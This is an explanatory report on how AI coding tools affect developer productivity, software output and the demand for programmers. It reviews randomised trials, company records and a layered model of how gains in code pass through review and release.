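# How AI coding tools affect software teams, firms and the demand for programmers

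## How software is produced, and what counts as productivity

AI coding tools are programs that write, change, test and explain computer code. They run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They came into wide use from 2022 onward, and by 2026 over 70% of software developers reported using AI every day, according to a survey that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite. ("Developer", "programmer" and "software engineer" mean much the same thing here.)

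People disagree about how AI coding tools will affect programmers' jobs. Many expect firms to need fewer developers because each one will produce more software in the same time. Whether they are right depends partly on how software is made, because writing code is one of several steps.

### From a customer's request to a working feature

Users of an invoicing program might want it to send reminders about unpaid bills. A product manager, who decides what the program should do, talks to customers and writes a specification of who gets a reminder, after how many days and in what words. The manager or a senior developer splits the specification into tasks and files each as an issue on a shared list. A developer takes an issue, opens a branch (a separate line of work on the code, where she can't disturb her colleagues) and writes the code, saving her work in commits as she goes. *Writing Code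 vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) defines a commit as a bundle of related changes, with a short description, that the team can later reverse.

When the reminders work on her own machine, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her changes into the code that everyone shares. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, describes the next steps in its guide *About pull requests*. Automated checks build the program and run its tests, colleagues comment line by line, and the developer revises. Once the reviewers approve and the checks pass, someone merges the branch. The merged changes reach customers only after a developer or an operations team packages them into a release, a numbered version of the program, and delivers it. Customers then have to notice the reminders and switch them on.

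Coding is a smaller part of software development than outsiders tend to think. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft measures its own engineering work, puts writing new code at about 15% of an average developer's day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging. Microsoft's main measure of speed is therefore the time from the first plan to when customers have the feature. A team can merge pull requests quickly and still be slow if the requirements are unclear or releases wait for a manager's approval. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI mainly shortens the execution.

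### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, was the first that many developers used. Chatbots arrived soon after, but developers had to copy the chatbot's code into the project by hand. The agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, could edit files and retry, but they ran on weak models. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the best model of the time solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that draws on real bug reports. From early 2025 developers could hand a whole task to a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor, which reads the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again while the developer watches and approves. Agents that work alone followed within months. In May 2025 GitHub let developers assign an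 issue to Copilot and get a pull request back. The same product now often does both supervised and unsupervised work. In an extreme case of unsupervised work, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, largely unattended, over eleven days.

Who does each step now varies a great deal between workplaces. At the mid-sized software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled "AI-authored" rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026, and automated reviewers came to cover more pull requests than human reviewers did. Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing. The visible share is far lower on public GitHub, where Amplifying (2026), a small research outfit, found a mark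 of agent authorship on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent pull requests it sampled, though that count misses agent-written pull requests that carry no mark. None of the three generations in Demirer and colleagues' scheme yet acts on the release itself.

### Speed, volume, productivity and profit

Claims about AI and programming often conflate four quantities. Task speed is how long one defined task takes. Volume is a count of output, such as lines of code or merged pull requests; researchers call the count per period throughput. Productivity compares output with the inputs used to produce it. *Questions and Answers*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, distinguishes labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, from total factor productivity, which compares output with a wider set of inputs that can include capital, energy, materials and services. Profit is revenue minus costs.

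A speedup on one task overstates the gain in productivity when that task is a small part of the job. Houck and colleagues consider the finding that AI cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%. If AI saved that much on all new code, which takes up 15% of a developer's day, it would free about 8% of the developer's time. If it saved as much on testing and debugging too, it would free about 17%. Agents that take over more of the day would raise these numbers, but the gain would still depend on both the time saved on each task and that task's share of the day.

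Volume also misleads because nobody knows what a line of code is worth. One organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) went from about four million AI-generated lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, roughly 45 times the earlier rate, and the practitioner who reported this could not put a monetary value on the increase. Merged pull requests are a better count because a person or team had to accept the work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses merges for that reason, and looks at failed automated checks separately because a merge does not show that the code works. He and colleagues also treat merged pull requests as only a proxy for productivity.

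Firms now pay for tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI providers bill, as well as for engineers' hours. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and found that they made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens. Some of the other tokens probably went into analysis and planning, which commits do not record, so the result is weak evidence of waste and better evidence that a firm cannot measure its output by its AI bill.

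An example with invented figures shows how far the four can diverge. A team of five works 200 hours a week and merges 20 pull requests, each worth $1,000 to customers. AI tools then halve the time it takes to write a change, and the team merges 32. Ten of the 32 repair faults that earlier, hastier changes introduced, and four add options that no customer uses, which leaves 18 worth paying for.

| Per week | Before AI | With AI |
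|---|---|---|
| Hours to write one change | 4 | 2 |
| Merged pull requests | 20 | 32 |
| Value to customers | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Hours worked by the team | 200 | 200 |
| Value per hour | $100 | $90 |
| Wages at $60 an hour | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of AI tools | $0 | $2,000 |
| Profit | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Volume is up 60% and labour productivity is down 10%. If the team instead ships 24 useful changes, productivity rises to $120 an hour at the old prices. But if rivals have the same tools and competition pushes prices down by a quarter, revenue is $18,000 and profit is still only $4,000, because the gain has gone to customers. A firm's accounts are therefore a poor guide to whether its programmers have become more productive.

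The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no productivity figures for programmers or any other occupation, because several occupations usually make one product together and its output can't be divided among them. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) instead divides US software output, adjusted for prices, by the number of developers. This is a reasonable substitute, but it counts the contributions of designers, sales staff and better computers as developers' productivity.

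### The argument that firms will need fewer programmers

Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, credited AI with a 30% rise in productivity, after a software migration planned for 231 days took 13. It also reported that the company would hire no more software engineers the next year. The argument from a faster project to a hiring decision depends on four premises.

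1. AI makes individual developers faster. This is false if the time they save on typing goes into writing instructions, waiting for the agent and correcting its work.
2. The gain reaches the team's finished work. This is false if some later step, such as review, has no spare capacity, so that code piles up in front of it. Such a step is a bottleneck, or in economists' language a weak link, and the part of the gain that gets past it is the pass-through. Demirer and colleagues estimate that all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%.
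3. The gain reaches the firm's output, meaning the value of what it sells. This is false if the extra releases hold features that few people want, or if developers spend the hours they save on work that no customer pays for.
4. Demand for software grows by less than productivity. This is false if cheaper and better software leads customers to buy so much more of it that the extra work outruns the labour saved. Bessen calculates that from 2022 to 2025 US software output grew 9.3% a year and output per developer 6.0%, so the number of developers rose.

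If all four hold, firms need fewer programmers. The last step is arithmetic, because the number of programmers equals total software output divided by output per programmer. If output per programmer rises by 30% and customers buy 10% more software, the industry needs about 15% fewer programmers. If customers buy 30% more, it needs the same number, and if they buy 50% more, it needs about 15% more. We therefore can't infer a change in headcount from Benioff's 30% figure without also knowing how much sales change.

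The fourth premise concerns demand across the whole market. A single firm with better tools can grow by taking customers from its rivals, and so hire while the industry shrinks. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. Managers who expect a gain from the tools may stop hiring before any gain arrives, so a fall in programmers' jobs would not prove that the tools work.

### How researchers test the premises

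Developers who take up AI differ from those who don't, which makes the effect of the tool hard to measure. In a randomised trial, researchers remove that difference by assigning the tool at random. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a gap in their results is the effect of the tool. But trials are usually less realistic than everyday work. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on many occupations and found that more than 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and that gains tended to shrink as studies moved from the laboratory to ordinary workplaces.

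When researchers can't randomise, they can use an event study, which lines people up by the date something happened to them, such as their first use of an AI tool, and tracks their output in the weeks before and after. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Apparent non-users in the same week might have been using AI privately, so they compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. People might also try a new tool just when they are getting busy, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To address this, they required the comparison developer to be about as active on the adoption date and over the preceding twelve weeks, and ran the same test on coding tools that do not use AI. They found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption, which is an important check in any event study.

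Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose developers who start using AI go from 10 to 14 pull requests a month, while colleagues who never use it go from 8 to 10. The adopters gained four, but two of those would probably have come anyway, for instance because a busy season began, so the estimated effect is two. The groups can start at different levels, because the method assumes only that they would have changed by the same amount without AI.

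He and colleagues applied this method to company records from January 2024 to April 2026, following 451 developers who took up AI in different months and using 113 who never did to estimate the shared trend. Early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than the others by this count before they used the tools, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have attributed that gap to AI. The method cannot rule out that developers started using AI just as they were given a big project. He and colleagues take their result as strong evidence that AI raised throughput, but they do not claim to know exactly by how much.

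### Openings, hires and employment

Labour demand is the number of workers firms want at a given wage, and no survey measures it directly. Researchers instead count openings, hires and employment, which can move in opposite directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* sets out how the main US survey of employers defines each one. A position counts as an opening if it is unfilled on the last business day of the month, work is available, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting for it from outside the firm. Hires are all additions to the payroll during the month, including rehired and seasonal staff. Employment is everyone on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

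Job openings are counted at one point in time and hires over a whole month, so adding them gives no meaningful total. In June 2026 US employers had 7.4 million openings and made 5.3 million hires, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Over the same month 5.4 million people quit, were laid off or left their jobs for other reasons. The change in employment is hires minus these separations. A firm with 100 programmers that loses ten in a year and replaces none ends the year with 90, without laying anyone off. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which AI affects employment through slower hiring of this kind, with no rise in departures. By contrast, a firm that fills most of its vacancies has fewer openings and more staff.

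The official counts have two gaps for programmers. The survey breaks its figures down by industry and size of workplace, so it counts a bank's programmers with the bank's other employees. It also counts contractors and consultants under their own employer, so a company that replaces staff programmers with an outside contractor shows a fall in employment even if the same people keep writing the same code.

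## How much faster individual developers work with AI

The argument that firms will need fewer programmers depends on AI making each developer faster. The individual gain is the change in one developer's speed or output from using AI tools. Researchers measure it by timing developers on a set task, counting the pull requests they merge each week, or asking them how much faster they think they are. These methods can give very different results for the same person. For instance, a developer who starts working longer hours can merge more pull requests without becoming any faster.

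### One task in JavaScript

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment with professional programmers, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave a random 45 GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. They timed each freelancer until the code passed twelve automated tests, and paid more for faster work, from $20 for over two and a half hours to $160 for under thirty minutes.

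Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 55.8% less time than the group without it, averaging 71 minutes instead of 161, or 2.3 times the speed. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) of 21% to 89%.

The task was close to ideal for autocomplete. Programmers have written countless small web servers, and nobody in the trial had to understand existing code, ask a colleague what a requirement meant or get the result through review. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The trial is good evidence that the gain can be large on this kind of task, but it provides little evidence about the gain over a working week.

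### Ordinary work at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials of an autocomplete tool among developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each gave the tool to a random subset of their developers. Across the 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

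That is less than a quarter of what the JavaScript result would imply, since someone who works 2.3 times as fast could finish 126% more in the same hours. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%, and the results differed between the three companies. Part of the problem is that developers in such trials often don't use the tool they receive, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* points out.

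### Experienced developers on code they know

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which AI made developers slower. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the large, mature open-source projects in the trial. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

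Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

When using AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Lack of practice may also have mattered. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, only one participant had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that person was 38% faster with AI. One person's result is weak evidence, but the software engineer Simon Willison also read the overall result as mainly a sign of how long these tools take to learn.

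The choice of tasks is another weak point. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reported holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended new work, where AI might have helped more.

### Why the follow-up gave no firm answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (the first runs from 38% less time to 9% more). METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

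Some developers refused to join METR's trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

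A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers keep out tasks that AI would speed up. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the other five, saving 25 of the 100 hours. If she keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven would take 70 hours by hand and 60 with AI, so the measured saving falls from 25% to 14%.

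Tasks had also become harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that its raw figures are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It also concluded that developers were probably getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it declined to say how much more.

### What developers believe they gain

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

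Time savings from AI can be larger than the gain in value, because people take on different work once AI makes it quick to do. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project. The same problem affects an estimate by METR (2026), which used records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff. METR estimated that they saved a factor of 1.5 to 13 in time on the tasks they gave to the tool, and it treats that range as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

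There are good reasons to discount the survey figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial was recording a slowdown at around that time. However, the trial studied different people and measured time instead of value.

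Self-reported results tend to be more positive across the research. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that 71% of the productivity results based on developers' perceptions were positive, against 55% of those based on objective measures. The wording of questionnaires explains some of this gap. A developer who disagrees with "my productivity is improved" may mean that it stayed the same or that it fell, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish the two.

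Developers sometimes underestimate the effect too. In the JavaScript trial, participants guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect. Because people seem to misjudge the effect in both directions, a survey average can't be corrected by simply lowering it.

### Agents in everyday use

Because developers now resist working without AI, much of the recent evidence comes from company records. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. It compares each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences in skill, role and team. It also controls for time spent in code editors and web browsers, because both Copilot use and pull requests rise in busy weeks.

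Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks when they didn't use it. The increase was 21% with light use and 39% with moderate use, so the benefit levelled off. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the result, because using Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Excel or Teams did not predict more pull requests. Shared deadlines don't explain it either, because an engineer's Copilot use barely predicted her teammates' output. The increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, which makes it unlikely that engineers were just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

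The study could not rule out that engineers turn to Copilot in weeks when the work suits it. If so, 40.5% is the gain in those weeks, and a manager who ordered everyone to use Copilot more would get a smaller one. Holding coding time constant causes an error in the other direction, because it leaves out any hours that Copilot saved.

These engineers used Copilot inside their code editors. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied what happened when Microsoft added Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands in a text window. They used data on colleagues who never used the agents to estimate how many pull requests engineers who were using them in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without them. Over the next 16 weeks, those engineers merged 24% more than estimated, with an interval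 from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected.

The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference within the margin of error, so it did not clearly fade. It was in addition to any gain the engineers already got from Copilot in their editors. Using Copilot CLI at all in a given week was associated with 25% more merged pull requests, and using Claude Code with 11% more. The choice of tool therefore seems to matter, although the two groups may have had different kinds of work. The researchers on both studies work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge.

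Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, according to Schulz in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Cursor published. Because this figure is for companies, it also reflects how teams reorganised their work around the agent. Sarkar later worked with Cursor on data from 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that developers used AI more as the models improved.

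### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tools | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | Time on one set task | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Tasks completed at work | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | AI code editor, early 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | 19% more time |
| METR, follow-up trial | Agents, late 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) |
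| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in the editor, 2025 | Pull requests, heaviest weeks against weeks without | 40.5% more |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| METR, survey | Any AI tool, 2026 | Developers' own estimate of speed | 3 times as fast |

Developers' output has risen with each generation of AI coding tools. Demirer and colleagues found a 180% rise in commits on GitHub, of which autocomplete accounts for 40 percentage points, supervised agents for 100 and agents that work alone for 40. But once developers have a capable agent, a better model may add little to measured output. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* uses the cutoff as a natural experiment, comparing 297 Fable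 5 users with 8,908 developers who stayed on the weaker Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Merging is an insensitive measure here. The developers who opened the sampled pull requests merged 95% of them themselves, and over 90% were merged whichever model was in use, so the share had little room to rise. The number merged each week could have risen more, but across six other model upgrades it rose by only 2.4%, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. One likely reason is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do.

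The gains from AI also depend on the type of task. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company worked with and without agents on two trial days. Agents matched or beat manual work on both days for only one task, which required highly repetitive code. The engineers were new to agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed by the second day. Wittig and colleagues likewise found that gains tend to shrink as tasks get more complex.

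A common explanation for METR's slowdown is that the developers knew their code well. Someone who has worked on a project for five years already knows what to change and has less to learn from an AI. METR's follow-up gives this explanation only mixed support. Its new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, but their measured time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

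The measured gain also depends on which developers a study includes. Among Microsoft engineers, those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none, and were also more likely to keep using it. Estimates based on people who chose a tool therefore probably overstate how much it would help a reluctant colleague. METR's second trial has the opposite bias, because the keenest users did not take part.

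Allowing for both biases, AI probably now makes individual developers faster, at least those who choose to use agents. The company figures, around 25–40% more pull requests, are a better guide to the size of the gain than the threefold speedup developers report.

### Novices and experts

Early studies mostly found that less experienced developers gained more. Peng and colleagues found weak evidence of this in the JavaScript trial. In the three company trials, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and had larger productivity gains from it, according to MIT Sloan. This makes sense for autocomplete, which supplies code that a senior developer could have typed from memory.

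With an agent, the developer's job is to describe the task well and notice when the result is wrong, and experience helps with both. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that in Sarkar's study nearly two in three opening messages to Cursor's agent asked it to write code, and that experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation of the code. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, RDEL's newsletter summary of the study, reports a small difference in planning, 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience, but says experienced developers asked for fewer explanations. Developers who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code.

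At Microsoft, senior engineers had about 22% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level ones, and junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds. One developer there doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use agents as effectively. Among people who used the agents, juniors and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers, whose merged pull requests rose 21% at three days' use a week. The estimated gain was largest for people in their first year at the company, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that new hires merge more each month anyway as they settle in. Pull request counts also can't show who gains more, because a junior's bug fix and a senior's redesign of a payment system each count as one.

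## Bottlenecks between written code and released software

Developers who choose to use agents probably merge 25–40% more pull requests. Premise 2 requires this gain to reach customers, which depends on how much of it carries through each later step and on whether one of those steps is a bottleneck.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to a developer's working time. Suppose coding takes 30 of every 100 hours and AI makes it twice as fast. The same work now takes 85 hours, 15 for coding and 70 for everything else, so in 100 hours the developer gets through 100/85 = 1.18 times as much. Coding speed has doubled and output has risen by about 18%. In general:

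output after ÷ output before = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/S)

P is the share of time that AI speeds up, and S is how many times faster that part becomes. Even if coding took no time, the developer would still need the other 70 hours, so output could rise by at most 43%.

A share of 30% is realistic. It matches Microsoft's estimate for coding, testing and debugging. Dubach also cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts writing and testing code at about 25–35% of the development cycle.

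Amdahl's law assumes that the 15 saved hours are spread across every stage of additional work, including specifying, reviewing and releasing. That is plausible for someone who does all of these herself. But if a separate release team is already at capacity, the saved hours only lengthen its queue, and output does not rise. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt made this argument about factories in his theory of constraints. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the theory to software, with code review as the constraint.

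### A chain of six layers

Demirer and colleagues built a model that covers both of these cases and others between them. They treat software production as a chain of six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Lines make up files, files make up commits, and so on. At every layer above the first, people combine what they receive from the layer below with effort of their own, such as checking that a set of changes works together or deciding that a project is ready to ship. For layer s, the model is

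yₛ = [α·yₛ₋₁^ρ + (1−α)·eₛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where yₛ is the layer's output, yₛ₋₁ is the output of the layer below, eₛ is the effort that goes in at this layer, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ depends on how easily more code can make up for less effort.

AI can raise eₛ by making the developer's own effort more productive, as autocomplete does, or by doing the work itself and leaving her to review it. In the second case, only the work she reviews counts, so if an agent opens ten pull requests and she has time to check four, the layer gains four. Autocomplete affects only lines of code. Supervised agents produce lines and files, and help with commits and pull requests. Agents that work alone produce everything up to the pull request. In the model, none of the tools helps with projects or releases.

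### How much of a gain gets through one layer

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, while the effort at the next layer stays the same. Dividing the next layer's new output by its old output gives the pass-through formula:

[θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

- A is the factor by which the lower layer's output rises. For a rise of 180%, A is 2.8.
- θ (theta) measures how much the next layer depends on what it receives. If it receives 1% more, its output rises by about θ percent.
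- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the incoming code and human effort. Near zero, each unit of code needs its own unit of effort, and extra code is useless without extra review. Above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a shortage of review.
- ρ (rho) has no meaning of its own. It is σ rewritten to make the algebra shorter.

If σ is 0.25, then ρ is −3. With A = 2.8 and an illustrative θ of 0.5, the next layer's output is multiplied by (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24, so it rises by about 24% when the lower layer's output nearly triples.

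| σ | Gain at the next layer when code rises 2.8-fold | Gain when code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | no limit |

At σ = 1 the formula reduces to A^θ, here the square root of 2.8, which gives the 67%. The right-hand column matters more for forecasts. At σ = 0.25, going from nearly triple the code to an unlimited amount adds two percentage points to the output gain, while at σ = 1 output would keep rising as coding tools improved.

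At σ = 0.5 the formula is identical to Amdahl's law, with θ in place of P and A in place of S, but the two rest on different assumptions. In Amdahl's law, each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every kind of work, and time saved on one kind can go to another. In the pass-through formula, effort at the next layer stays the same, and extra code can substitute for some of that effort.

### What happened on GitHub

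To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know when each developer started using AI. For Copilot, they used Microsoft's confidential subscription and usage records. For the other tools, they looked for traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts or the label that OpenAI's Codex agent puts on its branches. They compared each adopter, and the matched developer from a year earlier, with their own averages over the eleven weeks before adoption. They report the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the burst of activity that follows any new tool had faded.

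The table shows the rise at each layer. Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run, serves as a check.

| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
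| Docker | 183% | 68% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 12% |

The headline figures, such as the 180% rise in commits, add up the effects of each generation of tools, because developers who adopt a newer tool usually keep the older ones. Added up the same way, the number of projects a developer works on rises by 50% and releases by 30%. Autocomplete accounts for 10 percentage points of the rise in releases and supervised agents for 20. There is no separate figure for agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases and the researchers couldn't separate their code from everyone else's within a release.

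AI tools tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates the count of lines but can't explain the drop from commits to releases. The number of lines per commit did not fall, as it would have if AI had led developers to split the same work into smaller commits.

### Estimating the elasticity

Autocomplete affects only the first layer, so its results show most clearly how a gain shrinks from one layer to the next. Demirer and colleagues fitted a single pair of θ and σ for all layers to the autocomplete row of the table and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values and the 228% rise in lines, the formula predicts rises of 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases, compared with measured rises of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. Most of the loss comes at the first step, from lines to files, as the model predicts when code and effort are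 hard to substitute.

With these values, a tool that only wrote lines of code could raise releases by at most about 9%, even if it wrote unlimited lines. Autocomplete had therefore already raised releases by about as much as any such tool could. Supervised agents raised releases by twice that, which suggests that they also help with later steps. They increased lines of code by 741%, but the same formula predicts only about a third of the gains they produced in files, commits and pull requests.

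A tool's effect on releases also depends on where in the chain it is used. Under the fitted values, doubling the number of lines written raises releases by 8%, while doubling the number of pull requests raises them by 25%, because the second gain passes through only two more layers.

In a blog post on the paper by Demirer and colleagues, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas used Amdahl's law instead. He treated the rise in commits as the speedup S and the rise in releases as the gain in total output, then solved for P, the share of the work that AI speeds up. He got about 35% for autocomplete, 32% for supervised agents and 36% for all the tools together. If P stays at 35%, releases can rise by at most 53%, however fast coding becomes. Demirbas considers 35% plausible because developers spend between 20% and 40% of their week writing code. That match gives the estimate some support, but P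 would grow if AI began to speed up other steps. The 36% estimate is also unreliable because it includes commits by agents that work alone but no separate effect of those agents on releases.

### How far to trust the 30%

The Docker row weakens the study's evidence on releases. The researchers detected Docker users much as they detected Claude Code users, from a particular file in the project, so any tendency to take up new tools in busy periods should affect both groups alike. Docker might also make developers more productive, so they treat its effect as an upper limit on this bias. For commits, the limit is far below the effect of supervised agents. For releases, it is 12%, with a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with effects of 10% for autocomplete and 20% for supervised agents. The data therefore can't show that autocomplete raised releases by more than Docker did, and over half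 of the supervised agents' gain could in principle be bias. The estimate of σ has the same weakness, because it is based entirely on autocomplete figures that are similar to Docker's. The researchers call the estimate suggestive because the model is highly stylised.

The other placebo, a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, had no clear long-run effect on commits or releases, but the release estimate covers only the 273 subscribers who had enough earlier releases.

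The study's way of counting releases could understate the gain. For each developer and week, it counts how many of the projects she committed to in the past twelve weeks published at least one release. The count doesn't change if a project goes from one release a week to five, or puts twice as many features into each release. Teams also differ widely in how often they release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared five coding agents' own codebases with two conventional projects. The agent projects published a release for every 7 to 14 commits on average, GitHub's command-line tool for every 52, and Microsoft's code editor VS Code for every 421. A count of releases therefore partly reflects a team's habits. The effect on releases also grew gradually after adoption, as one would expect if shipping lags behind coding, so it may not have reached its full size after 30 weeks.

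The percentages are averages over individual developers, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 110. The average gain for these two is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. This matters because less active developers gained much more. When the researchers used raw counts to estimate the effect of supervised agents separately for each tenth of the sample, the tenth with the most commits gained 12%, and the tenth with the most releases before adoption gained none. A firm of busy professional developers should therefore expect smaller gains than the headline figures.

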